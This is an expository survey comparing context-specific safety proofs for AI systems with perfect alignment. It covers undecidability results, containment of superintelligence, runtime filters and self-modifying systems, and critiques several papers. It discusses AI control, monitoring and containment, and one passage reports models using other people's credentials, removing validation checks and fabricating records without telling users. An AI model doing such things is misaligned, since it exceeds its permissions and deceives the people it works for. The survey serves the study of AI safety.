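# Proving AI Systems Safe in Specific Deployment Contexts, Compared with Aligning Models in General

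## The two goals and how they differ

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. The word also refers to how closely a model's behaviour matches those intentions across all the situations it meets. Alignment is difficult because nobody writes down the rules by which a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) answers a question. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right on a great many examples, and on everything else the model does whatever those numbers happen to produce. A perfectly aligned model would behave as intended on every input, in every situation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* comes close to this standard when it describes the task as finding out how far people can trust a model to behave as intended in every situation it might encounter,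 though it adds that nobody can test this exhaustively.

The other goal is much narrower. Suppose a shop puts a language model behind its customer-service page and lets it issue refunds. The shop cares that no refund above £100 leaves its account without a manager's approval, but it may not care how the model answers questions about chemistry. The refund requirement is a safety property, a precise statement that some bad event never happens (or happens with at most a stated probability). The deployment context consists of the task, the users, the inputs they can send, the model's tools and permissions, and the system's surroundings. A specification formally states the property and the assumptions about the context under which the shop claims it. A context-specific proof shows that the system has the property whenever those assumptions hold.

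Engineers outside AI have long worked within stated conditions of use. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) give the example of self-driving cars, which engineers assess for a particular range of road layouts, speed limits and weather. McDermid et al. call this "downstream" safety, and use "upstream" safety for questions that go beyond any one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb.

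### Tests and proofs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers, including cases nobody has ever run. Testing records only what happens in the cases someone runs. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) illustrates the difference with sorting. People accept a sorting algorithm because someone can prove that it puts every admissible list in order, which a long record of correctly sorted lists would not establish. The proof works on the code. Roughly, it shows that the first few items are in order after one step and that each further step adds one more item without disturbing the order, so the whole list ends up in order, however long it is. This argument fits on a page and covers infinitely many lists.

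Neel Somani, a technologist with a background in quantitative finance, makes the case for proof to business readers in *Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary — But Still Not Enough* (2026). He argues that any nontrivial AI system has infinitely many possible inputs, so 10,000 test cases cover a negligible share of them, just as 1,000 do. This slightly understates the value of testing. If 10,000 cases drawn at random from real use produce no failure, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate in that kind of use is below about 3 in 10,000. But the sample can't rule out rarer failures or ones that an attacker deliberately searches for.

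Somani's main example, Robodebt, fits his argument less well than he suggests. Robodebt was the Australian government's automated system for recovering welfare debts, and it sent out false debt notices because of a flawed assumption about averaging people's income over time.

The rule itself was flawed. A proof that the software averaged income exactly as its specification required would have succeeded, and the false notices would still have gone out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal to build powerful AI around proofs, raises the same concern, warning that it is difficult to write specifications without a substantial gap between the specified and the intended behaviour.

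### The two goals as logical statements

For a model M, perfect alignment has this form:

$$\forall x \in X,\ \forall s \in S:\quad \text{Acceptable}(M, x, s)$$

In words: for every input x and every situation s, what the model does is acceptable. A context-specific proof establishes something else, about a system Y that contains a model:

$$\forall x \in X,\ \forall s \in S:\quad A(x, s) \Rightarrow P(Y, x, s)$$

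In words: whenever the assumptions A hold, the property P holds.

The arrow limits the guarantee to situations where A holds. In logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so if a customer finds a route to the refund system that A left out, the shop's theorem is still true but doesn't protect anyone.

The property is also narrower. P concerns only refunds over £100, while "acceptable" has to cover everything that designers and users want, including things they have never put into words. The proof would still hold if the assistant insulted customers, invented a returns policy or turned down every valid claim.

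The two goals also apply to different objects. M is a model, while Y also includes payment software, permission settings and perhaps a manager. This greatly affects what people can prove. If a few lines of ordinary code sit between the model and the bank and reject any request above £100 that lacks an approval, the shop can prove its property without knowing anything about the model, and the proof would hold even if the model were trying to steal.

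Neither statement implies the other. A model that tries to steal money can still satisfy P if it operates behind a sound limit, and a perfectly aligned model can request a £40 refund that buggy payment software turns into £4,000.

The proof in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) shows how narrow a proven property can be. It concerns a circuit (a small part of a neural network that does one job) in a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The circuit closes a quotation with the right mark, single or double. Somani fixed a list of 1,280 prompts in advance and proved that on every one the circuit chooses the same mark as a short reference program. He writes, "The domain is part of the claim", and records a counterexample from outside the list. The property concerns only which of the two characters scores higher and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. The circuit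 also differs from what training produced, because Somani replaced some of its components with small programs and recalibrated them.

Running every case on a finite list like this would prove the agreement just as well, as Somani notes about a smaller version of the experiment with 128 inputs per task. Mathematics is necessary when there are too many cases to run. For example, he also checks that the circuit's choice stays the same under every possible small change, within a continuous range, to the numbers inside it.

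### Safety as a property of a model

Some researchers doubt that it makes sense to call a model safe at all. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that people cannot meaningfully ask an AI safety question without specifying a context.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often can't see what makes a request harmful. A phishing email may look like an ordinary email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model never sees. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Similarly, most of what a would-be bioweapons attacker needs to ask concerns synthetic biology in general, so a model that was certain not to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Even a perfectly truthful model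 can help with disinformation, because a propagandist can ask it for accurate news summaries and add the slant elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

They limit the claim mainly to misuse and think it applies "less strongly" to accidents, bias and adversarial inputs. Even within misuse, they exempt the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text and content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also exempted non-consensual intimate imagery until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine who consented. They still see some use in alignment training and in red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some interventions belong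 at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Given the exceptions, the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest.

The argument supports judging systems rather than models, but it helps the case for proof less than it may seem to. A context-specific proof protects people inside a context that someone responsible controls, whereas the phisher runs the model in his own deployment, where he has no reason to accept anyone's assumptions or limits. The argument is also weakest where the model has the relevant context and nobody is misusing the model. OpenAI reports that its automated auditors caught models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. A well-built system might contain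 the damage, but the behaviour itself looks like a fault in the model.

David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, reaches a similar position by starting from what verification means in engineering. Verifying a system means checking it against requirements, so the requirements must exist and the system must be able to fail them. In his example, engineers rate a metal rod to bear a certain load for a certain time within a certain temperature range, and the same rod can pass for one application and fail for another. Language models have no comparable list of what they must do, what they must not do and where they should not be used. Manheim concludes that a model is unsafe if its developer releases it without saying what people can safely use it for and showing that it met a relevant standard.

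A rod bears the same weight with or without a certificate, but without one, the person standing under it loses the grounds for relying on it. Manheim is concerned with those grounds. In a later exchange, *AI safety “thought” is more-or-less evenly distributed*, he explained that he was correcting a mistake common outside the AI safety field, and that he thinks evaluations and red teaming are a great idea.

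### Where the paired claim comes from

The two goals often appear in a single argument, that perfect alignment is impossible but people can prove a system behaves safely in the settings where they rely on it. An early related blog post, *On the Impossibility of AI Alignment* (2023), sets "aligned" aside as fuzzy and considers a smaller goal, proving that a 1,000-line Python function will never print the word "paperclip". It describes such a proof as possible in theory but more or less beyond anyone's abilities in practice, so it offers little hope for either goal.

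Somani is more hopeful about the second half. His essay *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which The Signal's *Neel Somani* discussed in January 2026, is about the study of what happens inside neural networks. He rejects the aim of proving that a model will never produce harmful output, because the space of possible inputs is beyond "any existing or foreseeable verification technique". He compares the problem to verifying a web browser. Nobody can prove that Chrome will never crash, but engineers can prove that particular routines handle memory safely, or that the browser's sandbox prevents certain kinds of escape. For a language model, the counterpart would be a proof that it produces no harmful token (a word or piece of a word) on any input from a formally specified domain.

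Agarwal gives the most explicit formal account of the two goals. An ideal checking procedure would be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractable (its running time grows only moderately with the size of the model). Agarwal argues that over open-ended inputs, a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three. Someone who gives up completeness can get a sound certificate by restricting the claim to a bounded region that represents the expected deployment conditions.

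Agarwal demonstrates this on a toy network with two inputs. The property to prove is that the output stays at or above 0.5 everywhere in a square. A fast and sound method certified regions covering up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more. The network was 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the method may have been too weak for the larger regions, or the property may have been false somewhere in them.

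The impossibility half of the paper is less solid than it looks. One of its two theorems rests on undecidability (no single algorithm answers the question correctly for every program) and on related results about computing time. The other covers only what a checker can learn by querying the system. Agarwal gives the example of a system with one parameter, a threshold between 0 and 1, which counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. A checker limited to queries can't tell a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06 unless a query happens to land between them, but a checker who can look inside the system can read the threshold and compare it with 0.05. The sorting proof at the start of the paper also covers infinitely many lists without querying any of them.

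These texts also differ from the slogan in a more basic way. Somani and Agarwal both say that nobody can *prove* alignment across all inputs, but neither says that no model can *be* perfectly aligned. A model could in principle behave well everywhere without anyone being able to certify it. The stronger claim appears in papers like *The Alignment Trap* (2025), which calls perfect safety through machine learning "logically impossible". It argues that teaching a rule by example requires examples that mark out the rule's boundaries, and that collecting those requires complete knowledge of the rule in every context, which nobody has. On its face, this shows that examples can't guarantee the right rule, but a further argument is needed to show that a model could never arrive at the right rule from incomplete examples.

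Impossibility theorists disagree about what is impossible, but advocates of proof mostly don't need their results. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, says in his talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, wants mechanisms whose guarantees engineers can analyse before deployment, and it treats impossibility results as a sign that a problem needs restating. A collaborator of Tegmark's argues in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody needs to verify software in general, because engineers can design the systems they care about to be verifiable.

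Critics of safety proofs question their assumptions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. This is a problem for any proof that relies on a world model, a mathematical description of how the surroundings respond to the system. A commenter on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* asks how anyone would predict the movements of toddlers and kangaroos, and concludes that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved".

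Many researchers work on alignment without expecting perfection. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards incrementally, along with the models. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) aims for enough control over an AI's motivations to prevent rogue behaviour. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposes several overlapping safeguards, or "bumpers", an approach that by its own account largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) writes that he thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

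## What undecidability theorems show about checking alignment

Most claims that nobody can check whether an AI system is aligned go back to a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case.

The proof starts by supposing that someone has written a halting checker that is always right. A programmer then writes a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop on its own text. If the checker outputs "stops", the contrary program loops for ever; if it outputs "runs for ever", the contrary program stops at once. When the programmer runs the contrary program on its own text, the checker's output about that run is wrong in either case, which contradicts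 the assumption that the checker is always right. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare the checker to a library catalogue that predicts whether each book will have a sequel, until one author looks up the entry for his own book and does the reverse.

In 1953 H. G. Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem shows that for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has it. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Having fewer than 100 lines isn't a semantic property, and anyone can check it by counting. A property is non-trivial if at least one possible program has it and at least one lacks it.

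### From a safety checker to a halting checker

The argument behind Rice's theorem is easiest to follow with a concrete property, such as the shop's rule that no refund above £100 goes out without a manager's approval. Suppose a checker can read any program and correctly output "safe" or "unsafe" under this rule. Take any program T and any input I, and ask whether T halts on I.

1. Write a new program W. It first runs T on I in isolation, so that nothing T does reaches the bank. If T finishes, W then issues an unapproved refund of £500.
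2. If T halts on I, W breaks the rule. If T never halts, W never reaches its last line and never breaks the rule.
3. Run the safety checker on the text of W. The output "unsafe" means that T halts, and the output "safe" means that it doesn't.

$$W \text{ is safe} \iff T \text{ never halts on } I$$

The same recipe works for every T and every I, so the safety checker could be used to solve the halting problem. No program can solve it, so the checker can't exist. Rice's general proof replaces the £500 refund with behaviour chosen to suit the property being checked. If a program that never answers has the property, W ends by doing something that lacks it, and vice versa.

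The theorem is classical mathematics, and nobody in the debate disputes it. The disagreements are about what it implies for AI, and people often draw conclusions that it doesn't support.

Rice's theorem does not show that perfect alignment is impossible. It applies only to non-trivial properties, so anyone who uses it to argue that alignment is undecidable has already assumed that at least one perfectly aligned program exists. If there were none, a checker could output "misaligned" every time and always be right. The aligned program might be useless, however, such as one that replies "I can't help with that" to everything.

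Rice's theorem leaves open whether someone can verify a particular AI system. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that the theorem rules out only an algorithm that handles every program. His example is the class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the problem it solves belongs to NP, but mathematicians have proved that many individual problems do.

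In any formal proof system that never proves anything false, some safe programs have no proof of safety. If every safe program had one, anyone could check a program by running two searches side by side. One would try the program on all inputs, a few steps at a time, and watch for a forbidden refund. The other would go through all possible proofs in order of length, looking for one that shows the program is safe. One of the searches would eventually succeed, so together they would determine whether the program is safe. But no procedure can do this for every program. An engineer who fails to find a proof for his own program can't tell from the theorem whether the program is unsafe, safe but unprovable in the system, or provable with more searching.

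### Harm and containment

The best-known application to AI is *Superintelligence cannot be contained* by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. They consider a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether a program R will harm humans when its input D is the state of the world. A second function, Control(R, D), would run R if and only if R does no harm. Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs a program T on input I and then calls an operation, HarmHumans. HaltHarm is the refund program above with a different last line. The proof shows that no algorithm computes Harm for every program and input. Alfonseca et al. conclude that containing a superintelligence is "in principle, impossible".

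The step from harm to containment assumes that the superintelligent program R can simulate any other program, that its input D can contain any such program, and that R's language includes an explicit operation that harms humans. The ability to simulate other programs makes the result stronger in one way, because the theorem then covers even a single fixed system, with the arbitrary program supplied as input. If a system will run whatever program someone puts in its input, no algorithm can predict for every input whether the system will do harm.

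The argument depends on the system being able to perform a harmful operation, though. The shop's refund limit removes such an operation, so it works however unpredictable the model is. The definition of containment is also very demanding. A control strategy must stop R when there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. A strategy that blocked every harmful action and a few harmless ones would fail this definition, even though most people would be very happy to have it. Alfonseca et al. consider sealing the system off completely, but object that this would forgo its benefits. The theorem doesn't cover the many strategies that would block some harmless actions without blocking everything.

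They also discuss formal verification and dismiss it for superintelligence. They write that existing techniques handle only highly restricted programs and inputs, as in train scheduling, whereas a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change takes the state of the world as its input. This is a reasonable worry about how useful a verified system could be, but it is an engineering judgement that they don't prove. They also claim that a harm checker would have to simulate R in isolation and predict the consequences, but people often prove things about programs without running them, as with the sorting algorithm.

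Alfonseca et al. use busy beavers to show how hard containment is in practice. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as a program of its size can before stopping. Alfonseca et al. note that the best program found with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and that people believed about 40 others would run for ever but hadn't proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. Its members had no general algorithm for deciding whether a program halts, so they used several methods that each dealt with many programs and wrote individual proofs for the rest.

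In a preprint written partly as a reply to Alfonseca et al., Fox argues that containment isn't a semantic property. A machine might write a secret in its memory, erase it and then output something harmless, but anyone watching the memory would learn the secret. Two machines with identical outputs can therefore differ in whether they are contained, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Fox concludes that whether containment is decidable remains an open question.

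Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but the halting argument doesn't need it. If a machine runs a program T on an input I and then prints a secret, and running T leaks nothing, the machine is contained exactly when T never halts on I. A containment checker would therefore solve the halting problem. Fox suspects that containment will turn out to be undecidable, because people playing the part of an AI have talked human gatekeepers into releasing them. That is evidence about persuasion and has little to do with algorithms.

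### Programs assembled from proven parts

Melo and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a more hopeful conclusion. *Scientific Reports* published their article in May 2025, and an earlier preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), has the same main argument. They acknowledge that the article rephrases established theorems in light of AI and contains no experiments.

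The undecidability theorems show that no general method can check arbitrary programs. But developers can start with a finite set of parts that provably have some property, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. Every program built this way will have the property, and infinitely many different programs can be built.

Melo et al.'s first example is a neural network. Each layer performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear operations, so each layer finishes, and so does any finite stack of layers. This works because halting passes from the parts to the whole. It is much less clear what it would mean for alignment to do the same, since a single multiplication can't meaningfully be called aligned. Melo et al. don't supply a set of aligned parts for a language model, and they leave that application to future work.

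Alignment is decidable for a network that always halts and takes inputs of fixed length, provided that someone has written a judge function J that takes an input and an output and returns True if the output is acceptable. If inputs are L bits long, a computer could try all 2^L of them. But for prompts of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, there are 2^8000 possibilities, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Melo et al. mention 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit.

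They therefore propose a filter that runs while the system is in use. The model M produces an output, and the judge function evaluates it. If J rejects the output, the filter substitutes a default output o⁺ that J accepts for that input:

$$F(i) = \begin{cases} M(i) & \text{if } J(i, M(i)) = \text{True} \\ o^{+} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

F returns either a model output that J accepted or a default that J accepts, so J accepts everything F returns. As with the refund limit, this proof needs no knowledge of M. In the shop, J would accept any refund request up to £100 and any larger request with a manager's approval, and the default would be to pass the customer to a manager.

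Melo et al. require M to halt, because a judge can't evaluate an output that never arrives. A system that hangs still satisfies the refund rule, since it pays out nothing, but halting matters if the specification also requires that the customer get an answer. Chatbots meet the halting requirement easily, because developers cap the length of each reply.

Agents (programs that run a model repeatedly and let it use tools between runs) are harder. The number of runs may have no limit, and the agent acts on the world before it reaches a final answer, so the filter would need to check every action. Even then, a judge that checks one action at a time can miss the combined effect of several. For example, it could approve fifty refunds of £90 to the same customer. To catch this, J would need the history of the agent's actions as well as the latest request.

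To make agents halt, Melo et al. suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest an objective with a time penalty:

$$U(t, s) = R(s) - C(t)$$

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and the penalty C(t) keeps growing until it exceeds any possible reward. The paper presents both this penalty and a counter outside the model as guarantees, but the penalty is much weaker. The counter stops the model whatever it is trying to do, while the penalty stops it only if it maximises U. The penalty therefore relies on a trained model pursuing the objective its developers chose, and whether it does so is the problem the paper started with.

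They also overstate the importance of halting when they write that making it decidable makes alignment and other non-trivial properties decidable too. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs T on I for n steps, and issues a forbidden refund if T has finished by then. This program halts on every input, but it is safe on all inputs exactly when T never halts on I, so no algorithm can check the safety of every program of this kind. Primitive recursive functions are a large class whose standard programs always halt, yet *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) shows that it is undecidable whether such a function takes exactly one value. Rice's theorem itself fails for this class because some non-trivial properties are decidable. For example, the function's value on input 0 can be found by running it. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*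 (2015) characterises the properties that remain decidable. This objection doesn't affect the neural network example, whose inputs have a fixed length, but it does apply to an agent whose input can grow without limit.

Melo et al. acknowledge that the judge function remains the hard part. They illustrate the filter with an image classifier that outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat. Clipping the output guarantees a number between 0 and 1 for every picture, but that number may still be a poor estimate. Similarly, J for refunds only has to compare an amount with a limit and look for an approval, whereas J for "gives no harmful advice" would have to encode most of what people mean by harm. Melo et al. point to Constitutional Classifiers, trained filters that block harmful outputs, as a practical version of their scheme. With a trained classifier as the judge, the theorem guarantees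 only that every reply passes the classifier, which can mistakenly pass harmful replies.

The judge's task can also be undecidable. If the model's output is a program, as it is for a coding assistant, Rice's theorem covers the problem of deciding whether that program is safe to run. The judge could accept only code that comes with a proof of safety, but it would then reject a lot of good code.

### Finite systems and systems that change themselves

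Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that restricting AI to finite, halting machines doesn't solve the problem of checking alignment. The paper, a June 2026 preprint with no known peer review, mixes classical theorems with new ones.

Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can, in principle, decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, but in practice the search may be hopeless. He estimates that chess, though finite, has about 10^44 positions, too many for any computer to go through. More formally, he says that some specifications make the checking problem PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems have no fast general solution. But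 hardness describes how the computation required grows across a whole family of problems in the worst case, and he acknowledges that it doesn't make every specification intractable. For example, the refund limit is finite and takes a few minutes to check.

Gumbau Mezquita's other result about fixed systems is that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite systems. It rests on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can tell which logical sentences hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita treats these structures as possible hardware configurations. To prove the theorem, one can write, for any program, a sentence that describes a complete record of its run from start to stop, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. A finite record exists exactly when the program halts, so an algorithm that could tell which sentences hold in every finite structure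 would solve the halting problem.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out only a method that works for every case. A hospital that runs one system on one set of servers doesn't need a guarantee for every possible configuration, and even people who need a guarantee for every size can sometimes get one, as with sorting algorithms. Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AI that rewrites itself might take on any configuration, so its guarantee has to cover them all. Much of his case therefore depends on self-modification.

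He represents self-modification as a rule Φ that takes the text of a program and returns the text of its successor. He then proves that, for a certain class of rules, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its safety status stays the same after one step. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, because keeping the same status under Φ is a property of what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it. His theorem assumes that programs that behave alike always have successors that behave alike. This is an odd assumption for systems that edit their own code, because programs with the same behaviour but different code can easily have successors that behave differently.

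From this, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can take a system known to be safe now and decide whether it will be safe after its next change, but this doesn't follow. To tell whether a program's status changes, an algorithm has to handle both safe and unsafe programs, and telling them apart is already undecidable. In the paper's own example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the rule turns it into one that answers only the input 0. The successor of a safe program is therefore always unsafe, so an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe next" is right for every safe program.

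The argument works under a different rule, in which Φ treats whatever a program prints on input 0 as the text of another program T, and the successor runs T and then issues a forbidden refund. A program that only prints T is harmless before it is modified. Its successor is safe exactly when T never halts, so no algorithm can predict the outcome for every such program. This supports the weaker claim that prediction is impossible in general under some rules of self-modification, though it may be perfectly possible under others.

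Gumbau Mezquita's main conclusion is that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing, meaning that it computes the same function from some point on. The shop is a counterexample. Its model could retrain itself every night without ever settling on one function, and the refund rule would still hold each day as long as the updates can't change the code in front of the bank. He concedes something close to this when he discusses shielding, in which a fixed monitor surrounds the system. If the designer restricts Φ to a small set of permitted changes, the theorem may no longer apply, though the system becomes less able to improve itself.

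Another option is to install a new version only when it comes with a proof of safety that a fixed program has checked. If the first version is safe and the checker is sound, every later version is safe too. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the system has to halt while it waits for the check, and that the verifier would reject some legitimate actions because their proofs are too complex. Both are true, but they slow the system's improvement rather than prevent anyone from certifying its safety. His strongest claim, that a system can't be both verifiably safe and genuinely general, depends heavily on his definitions. He counts a system as general only if it can modify itself without restriction, so a model that could do every human job but never changed would count as narrow.

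He also argues that a second AI can't supervise the first, because an adequate supervisor would have to be just as general and would need its own supervisor. This is plausible if the supervisor has to verify everything the first AI does. But a supervisor that enforces only one rule, such as the refund limit, can be far simpler than the system it monitors.

Another theorem concerns verifiers that check a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs and pass it if everything there is correct. For any such verifier, there is a sequence of systems that all pass, although each one misbehaves on some other input. The preprint goes too far in extending this to every verifier that finishes in finite time, since some verifiers read the code instead of sampling behaviour. The preprint's most practical observation, which needs no deep theorem, is that a system will act without a certificate for a while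 if it starts using its new version before the check is complete. The remedy is to make the system wait until the check finishes.

Gumbau Mezquita distinguishes unverifiable systems from unsafe ones. He writes that his result "does not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe", and that whether a given system ever fails is an empirical question. Not everyone in this literature makes this distinction. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026) argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour, and that powerful enough models will therefore be unpredictable. But not every program written in an expressive language is unpredictable. Python can express any computation, yet a Python program that prints "hello" and stops is entirely predictable.

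## Other arguments that perfect alignment is impossible

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out the existence of a perfectly aligned model. Several other arguments are meant to show that no such model could exist, or that nobody could build or recognise one. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected more than 40 such results and conjectures and marked which had proofs. Some, like Rice's theorem, are limits on deduction. Others concern what anyone can learn from finite experience, different causes that produce identical data, conflicting aims, and problems that take too long to compute.

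### Values that conflict or can't be written down

Perfectly aligning a model requires a complete account of what people want from it. According to the specification argument, no such account exists, because people want incompatible things and nobody can fully list even their own values.

Suppose three managers of the shop must choose among a strict, a moderate and a lenient returns policy. The first ranks them strict, moderate, lenient. The second ranks them moderate, lenient, strict, and the third lenient, strict, moderate. Two of the three prefer strict to moderate, two prefer moderate to lenient, and two prefer lenient to strict, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule, majority voting included, can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, comparing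 any two options only by how people rank those two, and not letting one person's ranking always decide the group's.

Watching what people do isn't enough to determine what they want either. A man who loses at chess to his daughter may be a weak player, or he may be losing on purpose. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a proof that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to separate people's goals from their skill at pursuing them, so further assumptions are needed. Their survey also includes the claim that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules, but lists it as an unproven conjecture.

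This argument's main weakness is that a model doesn't always need a complete ranking. All three managers can agree that the assistant mustn't steal, whatever they think about returns. They can also let one person set the returns policy. That person would be a dictator in the sense of Arrow's theorem, but most shops have someone in that role. Letting one person decide does give up on satisfying everyone, and value conflict does rule out perfect alignment with everybody at once. But it matters much less when the aim is to follow one organisation's intentions.

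Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies a version of the problem that tolerates errors. In his model, N agents, some of them human, communicate until they approximately agree about M objectives, to within ε and with probability at least 1 − δ. He finds that even capable, cooperative AI agents face bottlenecks when the number of agents or the range of tasks grows large. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, his abstract for a talk, adds that efficient alignment remains possible under some conditions. These results limit how efficiently agents can be aligned but don't prove that alignment is impossible. In response, Nayebi's *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* looks for a narrower safety target, corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI accepts correction and shutdown.

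Jasper Yao argues in *The Alignment Trap* that teaching a rule by example requires already knowing the complete rule, which he calls the "enumeration paradox". He adds that developers use machine learning because they lack that knowledge, so he considers the method circular.

But people often label examples correctly without knowing the rule. Most people can recognize cats in photographs, for example, though very few could write down how they do it. Learning theory also shows that, for suitably limited classes of rules, a learner that fits enough random examples will probably be right about most new cases of the same kind. The rules that developers can't list may also not be the ones that matter for safety. The shop uses a language model because nobody can write down the rules of conversation, but its refund rule can be written in one line.

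Yao's partial answer is that the most important examples are too rare. Developers should expect to need about a million real cases to see a one-in-a-million disaster once. They can simulate rare events, as airlines do when training pilots for engine failure, but they can't simulate disasters that nobody has thought of. This is a good reason to doubt that examples can guarantee perfect safety.

### Safe models as a set of measure zero

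Yao claims that robustly safe networks have measure zero among neural networks made of ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive, and zero otherwise). Measure generalises length, area and volume. A line drawn across a square has zero area, so a dart thrown at the square at random will almost certainly miss the line. Similarly, a network with a million adjustable numbers can be treated as a point in a space with a million dimensions. If Yao were right, a random search of that space would never find a safe network.

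His proof uses a safety margin, the distance from a network's inputs to the nearest boundary where its behaviour changes from safe to unsafe. He argues that someone can always shrink the margin by changing the network's numbers slightly, so there are unsafe networks arbitrarily close to every safe one. But the proof also states that the margin changes continuously. If a network's margin is comfortably larger than required, a small enough change leaves it safe. A tiny network is enough to refute the theorem:

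$$\text{score}(x) = v \cdot \max(0,\ wx + c) + b$$

Suppose a score above zero triggers a forbidden refund. If v and b are both negative, the score is below zero for every input, whatever w and c are. Picking the signs of v and b at random produces such a network a quarter of the time. The theorem is supposed to cover this network even though it is useless.

Yao's own experiment also counts against the claim. Of the 50,000 linear policies he sampled at random, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below his threshold of 0.01. If such policies formed a set of measure zero, a random sample would almost certainly contain none. Yao presents the result as evidence that safe policies are extremely rare, but nobody had trained these policies to be safe.

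The claim is weaker still if small errors are allowed. Yao says that the result extends from perfect safety to any error tolerance, but his proof treats the policies that meet a loose tolerance as a subset of those that meet a strict one. The strict set is actually the subset, since any policy that fails at most once in 1,000 cases also meets a tolerance of 1 in 100. He also assumes that the error varies continuously with the network's parameters. If it does, and at least one perfectly safe network exists, then all networks close enough to that one are within tolerance, and together they take up a positive volume.

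A separate calculation in the paper gives the safe fraction of policies with m yes-or-no inputs as 2^(−2^m), which is 1 in 65,536 when m is 4. This assumes that exactly one policy is safe. If a rule instead forbids a particular answer on three of the 16 possible input combinations, one policy in eight is safe.

### The difficulty of checking every input

Yao's result about verification is sounder. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The question "Is this policy safe?" is in coNP because a single input that causes a forbidden refund proves that the answer is no. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists think none exists.

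Yao shows that checking safety is this hard by building a policy from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables. The policy acts unsafely exactly when the formula is false, so it is safe on all 2^m inputs if and only if the formula is always true. Deciding whether an arbitrary formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem, so checking an arbitrary policy is at least as hard. Unlike the halting argument, this one applies to systems that always stop.

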